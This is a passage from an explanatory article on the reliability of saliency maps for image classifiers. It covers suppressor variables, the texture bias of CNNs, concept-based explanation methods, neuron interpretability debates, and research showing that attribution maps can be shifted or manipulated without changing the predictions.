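Haufe and colleagues want an attribution method to highlight a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the label. They argue that most people who use heatmaps already assume this. For example, a doctor who checks a map against medical knowledge, or a scientist who looks for new signs of a disease, assumes that highlighted features carry information about the disease.

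The requirement would be harmful for an engineer. If a camera stops recording the wall, the classifier fails, and a map that left out the wall would hide that risk. A method cannot both show everything the output depends on and leave out everything unrelated to the label, because the output depends on $x_2$ even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the label. So it seems better to say that the map is correct to highlight the suppressor as something the network uses, and that the error is to conclude from the map that the suppressor is related to the label.

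Methods that leave suppressors out need data as well as a network. The Pattern method scores each input by its covariance with the output. In the example the output equals $s$, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1, f) = \mathrm{Var}(s) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \mathrm{Cov}(n, s) = 0$$

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. The method first approximates the model near one input with a linear one, for example using LIME, and then converts the linear model's weights in a similar way. It consistently outperformed other methods on XAI-TRIS, a set of artificial images in which the informative pixels are known.

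*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether removing correlations from the data would help. The images are 8 × 8 pixels and contain T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. Smoothing the background makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so a classifier can use pixels beside the shape to cancel noise on the shape. The smoothing lowered precision, the share of the top-ranked pixels that lie on the shapes. The researchers then transformed the images to make the pixels uncorrelated and trained new classifiers on them. Three of the five transformations brought average precision almost back to its level with unsmoothed noise, but the gains were uneven across 16 attribution methods and across types of network.

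XAI-TRIS counts a highlighted background pixel as a mistake even if the classifier depends on it. It therefore rewards maps for finding what predicts the label, so PatternLocal's good results on this benchmark do not show that it is more faithful to the network. Results on 8 × 8 images also do not indicate how common suppressors are in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that the influence of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and probably differs between applications.

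### A watermark with and without a link to the label

Larger images give a more direct test of whether a bright region indicates a link to the label. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained CNNs to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the training data, a translucent watermark covered a fixed area in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it appeared in half the pictures of each animal. A third version had no watermarks.

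The networks trained on the 80/20 data relied on the watermark. Their AUROC, the probability that a random dog picture gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture, was 0.92 when the test images had the same 80/20 split. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in dog and cat pictures. The networks trained on the balanced data stayed at about 0.89 on all test sets.

The researchers then compared saliency maps of the same test images with and without the watermark. They used integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, deconvolution and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation. For each map, they divided the average absolute score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. Adding the watermark raised this ratio for all the networks, including those trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence in the test image explained more than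 45% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%. An edge detector produced similar maps.

A heatmap that highlights the watermark is therefore poor evidence that the network had learned to use it as a cue for "dog". The watermark may still have affected the output. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test pictures had one, with an AUROC of 0.87 instead of 0.90, so the unfamiliar pattern probably disturbed their predictions. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, which might have helped distinguish a cue for "dog" from a disturbance.

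The maps for pictures without a watermark are more informative. For a network trained on the 80/20 data, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", so the area where it would be should matter as much as the mark itself. That area scored about the same as the rest of the image. This may be partly because some of these methods multiply by the pixel values. When the researchers reversed the encoding, so that bright pixels had small values, the watermark received much less attribution.

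### Agreement with radiologists' outlines

Medical researchers often check saliency maps against regions marked by experts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared maps from seven saliency methods with radiologists' outlines of abnormalities. Grad-CAM generally came closest, but all seven located the abnormalities significantly less well than human experts did. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complicated shapes, and did better when the network was more confident.

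These results are a good reason not to use the maps for finding abnormalities, but they are weaker evidence about what the networks depend on. A map can match the outline poorly because the map is coarse, because the network relies on something outside the outline, such as a hospital's marker on the film, or because of a suppressor. The network may also have found a real sign of disease that radiologists do not know about. Haufe and colleagues point out that an expert could then reject a correct explanation.

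Even a saliency map that matches the object exactly may not show what caused the prediction. In the masked VGG-16, a map that covered both animals would have scored perfectly on localisation, although the network had no access to one of them. Filters respond to an object wherever it appears, and a method that displays those responses can trace the object whether or not later layers use them. On a chest X-ray, the highlighted area could coincide with the diseased tissue while the output depended on a tube beside it or on signs of the patient's age in the bones.

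Testing whether the network depends on the highlighted tissue requires changing only that tissue in the X-ray, for instance by replacing it with a realistic healthy patch, and running the network again. If the output stays the same, the highlighted tissue had no effect on its own, perhaps because another region supplied the same evidence. If the output falls, the network depends on that tissue in that image, but establishing what the tissue means medically still requires studies of patients.

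## Why showing where does not show what

Suppose a saliency map passes every test so far. It highlights a cat, and when an engineer replaces the cat with realistic background, the logit for "cat" falls sharply, so the network does depend on that region. The engineer still doesn't know which of the cat's features mattered. Its fur texture, colour, outline and pointed ears all lie in the highlighted region, so the map fits several explanations of the decision.

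### One region and four classifiers

Four hypothetical classifiers each respond to one property of a ginger cat. Each gives "cat" a logit of 4 when its property is present and 0 when it is absent.

| Property the classifier responds to | Original photo | Body covered | Black silhouette | Square of fur | Photo in grey | Ears painted out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur texture | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
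| Overall outline | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Ginger colour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pointed ears | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Covering the body lowers all four logits from 4 to 0, so occlusion gives the body the same score for every classifier. The classifiers can be distinguished using the last four columns, because each of those pictures keeps some properties and removes others. A grey square or a blurred patch removes every property in a region at once. Smaller squares would help isolate the ears, which are in a separate place, but they couldn't separate the fur's colour from its texture, because both are in the same place at any scale.

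Grad-CAM loses the information about which features contributed when it sums the weighted feature maps, $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$, to get the map's value at each cell. If only a fur filter responds, with a response of 5 and a weight of 0.6, the map shows a 3. It also shows a 3 if only an ear filter responds, with a response of 2 and a weight of 1.5. The last convolutional layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 256 filters, so Grad-CAM would reduce 256 products at each position to a single number.

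### Texture and outline in a picture of a cat

A saliency map doesn't show what the network detected in the highlighted region, so people tend to assume that the network recognises things the way they do. Someone who sees a highlighted cat will probably think that the network recognised the cat by its shape, but there is a lot of evidence that CNNs often do something else.

*Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) tested VGG-19 on 40 silhouettes, each filled with the surface of a different object. The network's first choice matched the shape for only 5 of them, and the shape's class ranked 209th on average. Shape mattered more for rigid, man-made objects, while texture mattered more for animals.

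The best-known version of this test is by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). It began with the observation that a little noise ruins a network's accuracy. Geirhos told Quanta Magazine in *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) that noise leaves an object's outline more or less intact but quickly distorts the local structure of the image. The researchers therefore made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 classified that cat as an Indian elephant with 63.9% probability. The full test used 1,280 pictures in 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of the ResNet-50's.

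A map for "Indian elephant" on this picture would presumably highlight the cat's body, and a map for "cat" might too. This is another way that different classes can produce nearly identical maps.

Newer networks still have trouble with outlines. A study in *iScience* by Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. They turned some into black silhouettes, some into patches of texture such as fur with no visible contour, and some into a field of many small copies of an object, which keeps the inner details but destroys the overall outline. None of the networks reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and they consistently did worse than people on silhouettes.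 Rhein-Zeitung's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) mentions one mistake in which cats were identified as a "crossword puzzle".

The same answer came up with the flatworm photograph in which Jain and colleagues blacked out patches. Large areas of pure black are rare in training photographs, so a network may misclassify a silhouette partly because it is black. Failure on silhouettes therefore doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the outline of an ordinary cat.

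*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) describes a test using pictures with filled-in surfaces that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the outer contour was the only shape cue, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials. Five high-performing networks did so in 35% and named the texture in 27%. The researchers told people which cue to use but recorded the networks' probabilities for both. This difference can't account for the whole gap, since the two network figures add up to only 62%. These networks matched the shape slightly more often than the texture, while the ResNet-50 of 2019 was strongly biased toward texture. However, the two sets of pictures aren't directly comparable.

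In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) broke the outlines of objects such as bananas and shovels into fragments and showed them to 50 people and 1,038 networks. Most of the networks did barely better than chance, but those trained on very large datasets began to approach human performance.

Researchers disagree about why CNNs favor texture over shape. *CNNs Don't See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) argues that texture bias is built into feed-forward CNNs and that no amount of data or augmentation will remove it. Results from Geirhos and colleagues count against the strong form of this claim. When they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, which makes texture useless as a cue, its share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. However, a network could reach 81% by using fragments of outline without combining them into a whole.

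*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tests more directly whether networks use overall shape. It uses pairs of pictures made of the same patches, arranged to show a different object in each, and a network has to name both objects. BagNet, a CNN limited to small patches, scores at chance, so clues at the seams between patches can't explain success. Scores varied widely between networks, and the paper recommends designs that combine local texture with overall shape instead of treating them as alternatives.

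When a saliency map highlights a cat, there is therefore no default assumption to make about which feature of the cat the network used. Texture is a better guess than shape for a ResNet-50 from 2019, but a worse guess for some later networks. Within any network, the answer may also differ between classes, such as cats and teapots.

### When a location is enough to predict the network

Researchers can test whether a saliency map conveys what matters by asking people to predict the network's answer for pictures they haven't seen. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports such a test with 1,150 online participants. Participants first studied photographs with the network's predictions. Most also saw saliency maps from one of several methods, while a control group saw none. All participants then predicted the network's output for new photographs, without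 maps.

The study had three tasks. In the first, the network separated huskies from wolves using a bias in the backgrounds of the training photographs. In the second, it sorted leaves that most people can't tell apart. In the third, it separated red foxes from kit foxes, two ImageNet classes that it often confused. Maps from some methods clearly helped with the first two tasks, to quite different degrees, but none helped with the foxes.

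The difference between showing a location and identifying a feature would explain this pattern. If the map for "wolf" highlights the ground, a participant can see snow there and guess that the classifier relies on it. If a map highlights the edge of a leaf, a novice learns where to look and can compare the edges. With the foxes, the map highlights the fox, which people already assumed the classifier used. They needed to know whether the ears, the colour or the texture of the coat decided the classification.

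Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found a similar split within a single study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They divided 64 people into four groups, who saw either saliency maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the network's scores, both or neither. After looking at examples, participants predicted whether the network would recognise an object in a new photograph, and named features they thought it was sensitive to. Those who had seen maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those who hadn't, a small gain given that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The maps did help people to mention particular features that the network responded to. But someone who knows that a network responds to a horse's saddle, for example, still may not know whether it will recognise a horse without one.

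Scores from automatic tests are a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) gave 166 people maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM improved participants' understanding of the network most, but guided backpropagation scored best on the mathematical measures. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the three methods. Some of the mathematical measures were related to understanding, but often in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected.

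People also have trouble judging a prediction by its map. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations on nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another, they saw explanations for four candidate classes and picked the correct class about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A highlight on a bird's wing looks reasonable beside almost any bird's name, and a reader who already believes the label will think of a reason why the wing supports it.

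### Splitting a map by channel

Each channel in a convolutional layer belongs to one filter and outputs one feature map. If Grad-CAM loses information about the feature when it adds up the channels, one remedy is to keep them separate. *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) does this with concept relevance propagation.

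The method builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, the program adds up the shares of the class score in each channel. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 4.0, of which channel 17 receives 2.4, channel 88 receives 1.2 and all the others together receive 0.4. The program then sets every share outside channel 17 to zero and continues propagating back to the pixels. The resulting map shows only the pixels that affected the logit through channel 17, and its scores add up to about 2.4. Repeating the process for the other channels splits the original heatmap into one map per channel.

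The layers still need labels, so the method collects example images for each channel and crops them to the relevant part. Older tools chose the images that activate a channel most strongly, whereas Achtibat and colleagues choose those in which the channel contributes most to the output. A channel for stripes might respond most strongly to zebra crossings, but the images in which it contributes most to the "tabby cat" output would show striped fur, which is more useful to someone asking about a cat. If the examples for channel 17 show fur and those for channel 88 show ears, a reader can guess that fur supplied about 60% of the logit.

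The channel maps in such an explanation are less reliable than the example images. Sixt and colleagues' theorem about the $z^+$-rule applies to these maps too, because each comes from the same kind of backward pass. If the pass uses that rule through many layers, the maps for two channels can become alike even when the channels detect different things. The example images then provide nearly all the information about what the network found.

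### Finding concepts by factorising activations

Networks often spread a feature across several channels, and a method that looks at one channel at a time will miss it. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) look for recurring combinations in *CRAFT*. The program takes photographs that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records the average response of every channel to each crop. This gives a table $A$ with one row per crop, in which no entry is negative because of the ReLU. It then approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones, again without negative entries:

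$$A \approx U W$$

Each row of $W$ is a concept, defined as a fixed combination of channels. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one crop. If one concept is (2, 1, 0) and another is (0, 1, 3), a crop with responses (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first and one of the second. Because negative numbers are not allowed, concepts can only add up, so each tends to correspond to a visible part or material.

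To find out which concepts matter for the class, the program scales the entries of $U$ up and down at random, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the logit $f$. Concept $i$ gets the share of the variation in the logit that remains, on average, when all other concepts are held fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

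For the logit $3u_1 + u_2$, with both amounts varying independently and equally, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. This measure also works when one concept can substitute for the other. If the logit is $\max(u_1, u_2)$ and each concept is on or off with equal probability, both score ⅔. In the earlier example of the maximum function, removing one concept at a time from the full image gave both a score of zero.

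Fel and colleagues' main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet-50 classified as a shovel. A conventional heatmap marks parts of the picture but doesn't explain the label. CRAFT identified two influential concepts and illustrated them with crops from other "shovel" pictures. One looked like dirt and the other like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow off a driveway. The astronaut's trousers presumably resembled ski pants.

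Fel and colleagues also tested CRAFT on Colin and colleagues' three tasks. It significantly improved people's predictions in two of them, but the fox task remained the exception. Concepts from the two fox classes may look too similar for a person to tell apart, even when the network's activations differ.

### Attaching a name to a region

CRAFT leaves people to describe the concepts it finds. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) instead has the user choose a concept, such as "spotted", and collect pictures that show it, plus a set of unrelated pictures. The program finds a direction in a chosen layer's activations that separates the two sets. It combines the layer's feature maps according to that direction to produce a map of where the concept appears in a new photograph. A generalisation of integrated gradients then estimates how much the concept contributed to the logit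 of any class.

In one case, a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" supplied more than half of the logit for "dalmatian". An ordinary saliency map could have marked the ox's hide, and a reader might have concluded that the network had mistaken the animal's build for a dog's. The concept score offers a specific alternative explanation, the spots, which someone can test by painting the ox a single colour in the image and running the network again.

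The score depends on which concepts the user thought of. Suppose a layer has two channels and responds to the ox with (4, 3). Let the direction for "spotted" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "black and white" be (0.6, 0.8). The projections are

$$4 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6 = 5.0, \qquad 4 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 4.8$$

The response has a length of 5, so either concept seems to account for nearly all of it. Pictures of spotted things and black-and-white things overlap heavily, so directions learned from them could easily be this close. A user who tested only one of the concepts would confidently conclude that it explained the response. Testing a picture of an ox with brown spots, or one with black and white stripes, would help to decide between them.

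### Examples, mixtures and names

The choice of example pictures affects all three methods. In the factorisation above, the crop with responses (4, 3, 3) is a mixture of two concepts, but someone who factorised that crop alone would get (4, 3, 3) as a single concept and might call it "cat". The number of concepts is also a setting, and changing it can merge or split them. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the dataset of labelled examples can profoundly change the explanation of the same network. It also found that many of the concepts were harder for a network to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. A classifier could hardly have recognised a bedroom through a concept harder to learn than "bedroom". The paper also found that people could use at most about 32 concepts in practice, while some methods offered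 hundreds.

Channels that respond to unrelated things are mostly a problem for concept relevance propagation. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes neurons in vision models that respond to clusters as unrelated as "poetry" and "dice". (A neuron in a convolutional layer corresponds to a channel here.) If channel 17 responds to both fur and gravel, its contribution of 2.4 to the logit could have come from the cat or from the path the cat is sitting on. The channel's map helps by showing the location, but not if the network responds to the cat's fur as if it were gravel.

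The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores features in overlapping combinations of neurons and so can represent more features than it has neurons. Methods such as CRAFT and Visual-TCAV, which find directions across many channels, can in principle recover features that no single channel represents.

People still have to name the features. "Ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of a few crops, which would also fit "padded fabric", "legs" or "bright folds against a dark background". Each name leads to a different prediction about the next photograph. If the feature was legs, for example, the classifier would still label an astronaut in smooth trousers as a shovel.

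### Cammarata's case for readable neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, challenges the belief that neurons are hopeless mixtures. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. Much of it is about InceptionV1, the image classifier on which Cammarata and other researchers had based that belief.

The standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. If that is right, "cat" and "car" were both wrong labels for the neuron, even though a saliency map of it would have correctly marked the cat's face.

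Another piece of evidence was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later layers to use. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture and weak tools for the difficulty of interpreting its late layers. In a version retrained at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that have since become standard, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas researchers had found almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small ones used coarser categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, a small version had one neuron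 for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

On this account, most of the remaining odd mixtures develop in steps. A neuron first responds to one thing and later to others related to it, so the final set looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the steps. For example, a language-model neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

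The essay extends the case to language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs and 2–4% remained unexplained, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI in 2023 could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model. The new percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weaker activations are considered. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Naming it from its strongest examples alone would make its role seem too narrow, and the same problem applies to naming neurons from example images.

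Two follow-ups support the general idea, also in language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, although one neuron for Colorado has a rare second use for tornadoes. Cammarata is a co-author, so this isn't independent confirmation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name John for two unrelated questions, one about the password cracker John the Ripper and one about who wrote one of the Gospels, but the automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention John. Achtibat and colleagues chose example images by contribution for a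 similar reason.

Critics doubt that this amounts to understanding. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model. The 90% and 0.01% figures probably differ largely because they reflect different standards. A good description of when each neuron fires falls far short of explaining how thousands of them produce an answer.

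For image classifiers, this would let an engineer split a map by channel and trust the pieces without first training a second model to untangle the features. But Cammarata's best results come from an improved architecture. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 design, the deep layers were still messy, so the result is less useful for explaining older networks already in use. A readable channel can also be too general to show which feature of an object mattered. In a small network, the channel behind a highlighted cat might respond to cats in general. Its examples would then show cats of every kind, and the engineer still couldn't tell whether the fur, outline, colour or ears mattered. In a larger network, the channel might be specific enough to suggest one of these, such as the fur, and repainting the fur would then show whether the prediction depends on it.

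## How maps change when the image changes

Deliberately repainting a cat's fur in an image is one way to test an explanation. Saliency maps can also change after alterations that people can't see or that can't affect any prediction.

### A shift that the network cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network to cancel it. A unit in the first layer multiplies the pixels by its weights and adds a bias, $w^{T}x + b$. If every image shifts by $m$ and the bias becomes $b - w^{T}m$, the total stays the same:

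$$w^{T}(x+m) + (b - w^{T}m) = w^{T}x + b$$

All later layers then compute the same numbers as before. Suppose there is one pixel with value 1, weight 2 and bias 0. Shifting the pixel by −1 makes it 0, and changing the bias to 2 keeps the output at 2.

| | Original | Shifted by −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 × 1 + 0 = 2 | 2 × 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Input gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
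| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 2 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 | 2 × (0 − (−1)) = 2 |

Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel range from 0–1 to −1–0 for a fully connected network that classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy. The maps from the input gradient and guided backpropagation didn't change. The maps from gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero did change. SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was averaging.

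The choice of baseline explains these results. Zero means black in the original images and white in the shifted ones. Gradient times input implicitly compares each pixel with zero, so after the shift it gives white pixels a score of zero. A black baseline moves from 0 to −1 along with the pixels, so the difference between each pixel and the baseline stays the same. Each map is correct relative to its own baseline, but few people looking at a heatmap know what colour zero stood for. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that heatmaps can be sensitive to preprocessing, and a baseline fixed at zero is one possible cause.

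The researchers then shifted each pixel by a different amount to make the map show a hand-drawn cat. Under gradient times input, a pixel gets a score of $s$ if its shifted value is $s$ divided by the gradient. With a gradient of 2 and a desired score of 1, the pixel must become 0.5. The researchers limited the shifts to 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and the map then showed a cat as the explanation for a digit. The cat also appeared with integrated gradients and a black baseline, because a single-colour baseline can't match a shift that varies across the image.

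This trick would be harder to use on a CNN. A convolutional filter has the same bias at every position, so the bias can cancel a uniform shift (except near zero-padded borders) but not one that varies across the image, such as an added picture of a cat.

### Small changes chosen to move the map

Someone who can edit only the image can still manipulate the map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for image edits that changed the map as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. In their main examples, each pixel value could move by at most 8 of 256 brightness levels. They tried lowering the scores of the highest-ranked pixels, moving the map's centre of mass, and concentrating the scores in a chosen region.

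"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested the input gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs, using a small CNN called SqueezeNet. All three methods gave very different maps for images that looked the same, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate. In one photograph, the highest scores moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it, while the network still predicted "trailer truck".

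Random changes also disturbed the ranking. When every pixel value moved randomly up or down by 8 levels, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. (In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, two unrelated rankings would share about 2% of their top 1,000.) The overall shape of the maps stayed much the same, however, so a person might not have noticed much difference.

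Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, chose the entire map in advance. If $h(x)$ is the map for image $x$, $g(x)$ is the network's output and $h^t$ is the target map, their program looks for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert g(x') - g(x)\rVert^2$$

The first term makes the map resemble the target, the second keeps the output the same, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The researchers altered a photograph of a dog so that its map resembled that of a cat photograph. They altered another image so that its map contained the words "this explanation was manipulated".

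They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images for each: the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and PatternAttribution, which uses patterns learned from the data. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six. Every predicted label stayed the same, and the output typically changed by about 0.001. The researchers compared the images afterwards, rather than setting a fixed limit on each pixel, and found the changes hardly perceptible. Gradient maps from three other CNNs were about as easy to manipulate.

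Guided backpropagation shows that a method can be very sensitive to invisible changes in the image while being insensitive to much of what the network has learned. Its maps hardly depend on how the later layers choose a class.

### Why a tiny step can turn the gradient

The images that give the network the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map of hills. The gradient is always at right angles to this surface. A small step along the surface doesn't change the output. The step hardly turns the gradient if the surface is nearly flat there, but can turn it completely if the surface bends sharply.

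A ReLU network can have such a bend wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, one ReLU can compute the larger of two inputs:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At (0.505, 0.495), the output is 0.505 and the gradient is (1, 0). Swapping the two values changes each by 0.01, or about two and a half brightness levels. The output is still 0.505, but the gradient is now (0, 1), so the map now highlights the second pixel instead of the first.

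Dombrowski and colleagues smooth the bend by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large $\beta$ makes it almost identical to a ReLU, and a small one makes the corner rounder. In the example, the gradients become:

| Function | Gradient at (0.505, 0.495) | Gradient at (0.495, 0.505) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
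| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

They also proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn. If $h$ is the gradient scaled to length one, and $d$ is the shortest distance between images $p$ and $p_0$ along the surface of equal output, then

$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le \beta\,C\,d$$

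Halving $\beta$ halves the limit. In the proof, the constant $C$ depends on the product of the sizes of every layer's weights, so in a deep network the limit could be too high to guarantee a stable map. $d$ can also be large for two images that are close together, because the path between them along a strongly curved surface can be long.

Lowering $\beta$ to about 1 while computing the map recovered the original explanations of manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed maps still had some effect, but much less. SmoothGrad gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 backward passes instead of one.

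Like a SmoothGrad map, the smoothed map explains a different function from the one that made the prediction. For the maximum function, this may be an improvement, because equal scores show that either input is enough. In deep networks, it's less clear that this is an improvement. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that as $\beta$ falls, gradient maps come to resemble those of guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation, which often look nearly the same for every class. Some of the extra stability could therefore come from losing information about the class.

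Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the number of pixels matters too. Suppose a unit has 150,528 inputs, one for each colour value in a 224 × 224 photograph, and its weights are equal in size with squares that add up to 1. Moving every input by 0.03 in the direction of its weight changes the unit's total by

$$0.03 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12$$

The change is only about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs. A barely visible alteration can therefore push units much further past their switching points in a large photograph than in a small one. CIFAR-10 maps were indeed harder to manipulate than ImageNet maps, although the experiments used different networks.

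Someone who can retrain the classifier can change its maps even more freely. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) explains that predictions on real data do not determine the gradient in directions that lead away from the data. If two pixels are equal in every image, the functions $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $12x_1 - 10x_2$ give the same output on every image. Their gradients are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (12, −10), so a dishonest developer could pick the function with the most reassuring map.

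### Blur, compression, rotation and stain

Ordinary changes to an image often alter the prediction, and the map should then change too. If fog hides a dog and the network starts to respond to the background, a faithful map should highlight the background. *AR2* (2025) compared class activation maps for clean and corrupted photographs. Common corruptions moved the highlighted regions, and these shifts correlated strongly with lost accuracy.

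Concept bottleneck models provide a useful comparison. They score named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour, and use those scores to choose the class, so the explanation is part of the calculation. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) measured how the scores changed under five levels of corruption. For one model, the mildest and strongest levels gave these results:

| Corruption | Correlation with original concept scores | Accuracy |
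|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.78 → 0.21 | 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Motion blur | 0.80 → 0.36 | 0.61 → 0.18 |
| JPEG compression | 0.81 → 0.54 | 0.62 → 0.31 |
| Fog | 0.78 → 0.51 | 0.60 → 0.33 |

The corruption had changed the model's calculation, so the scores changed a great deal but still described what the model used to choose a class.

When an image is rotated, its saliency map should rotate with it, so a fair test rotates the new map back before comparing it with the old one. Even then, a correct map may differ, because a CNN's filters slide across the image but don't turn. A filter that detects a cat's upright ears may miss them when the cat is on its side.

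Shifting the image by one pixel can also change the map. In the earlier checkerboard example, the shift would put the −1 in each block of four pixels on a different part of the object.

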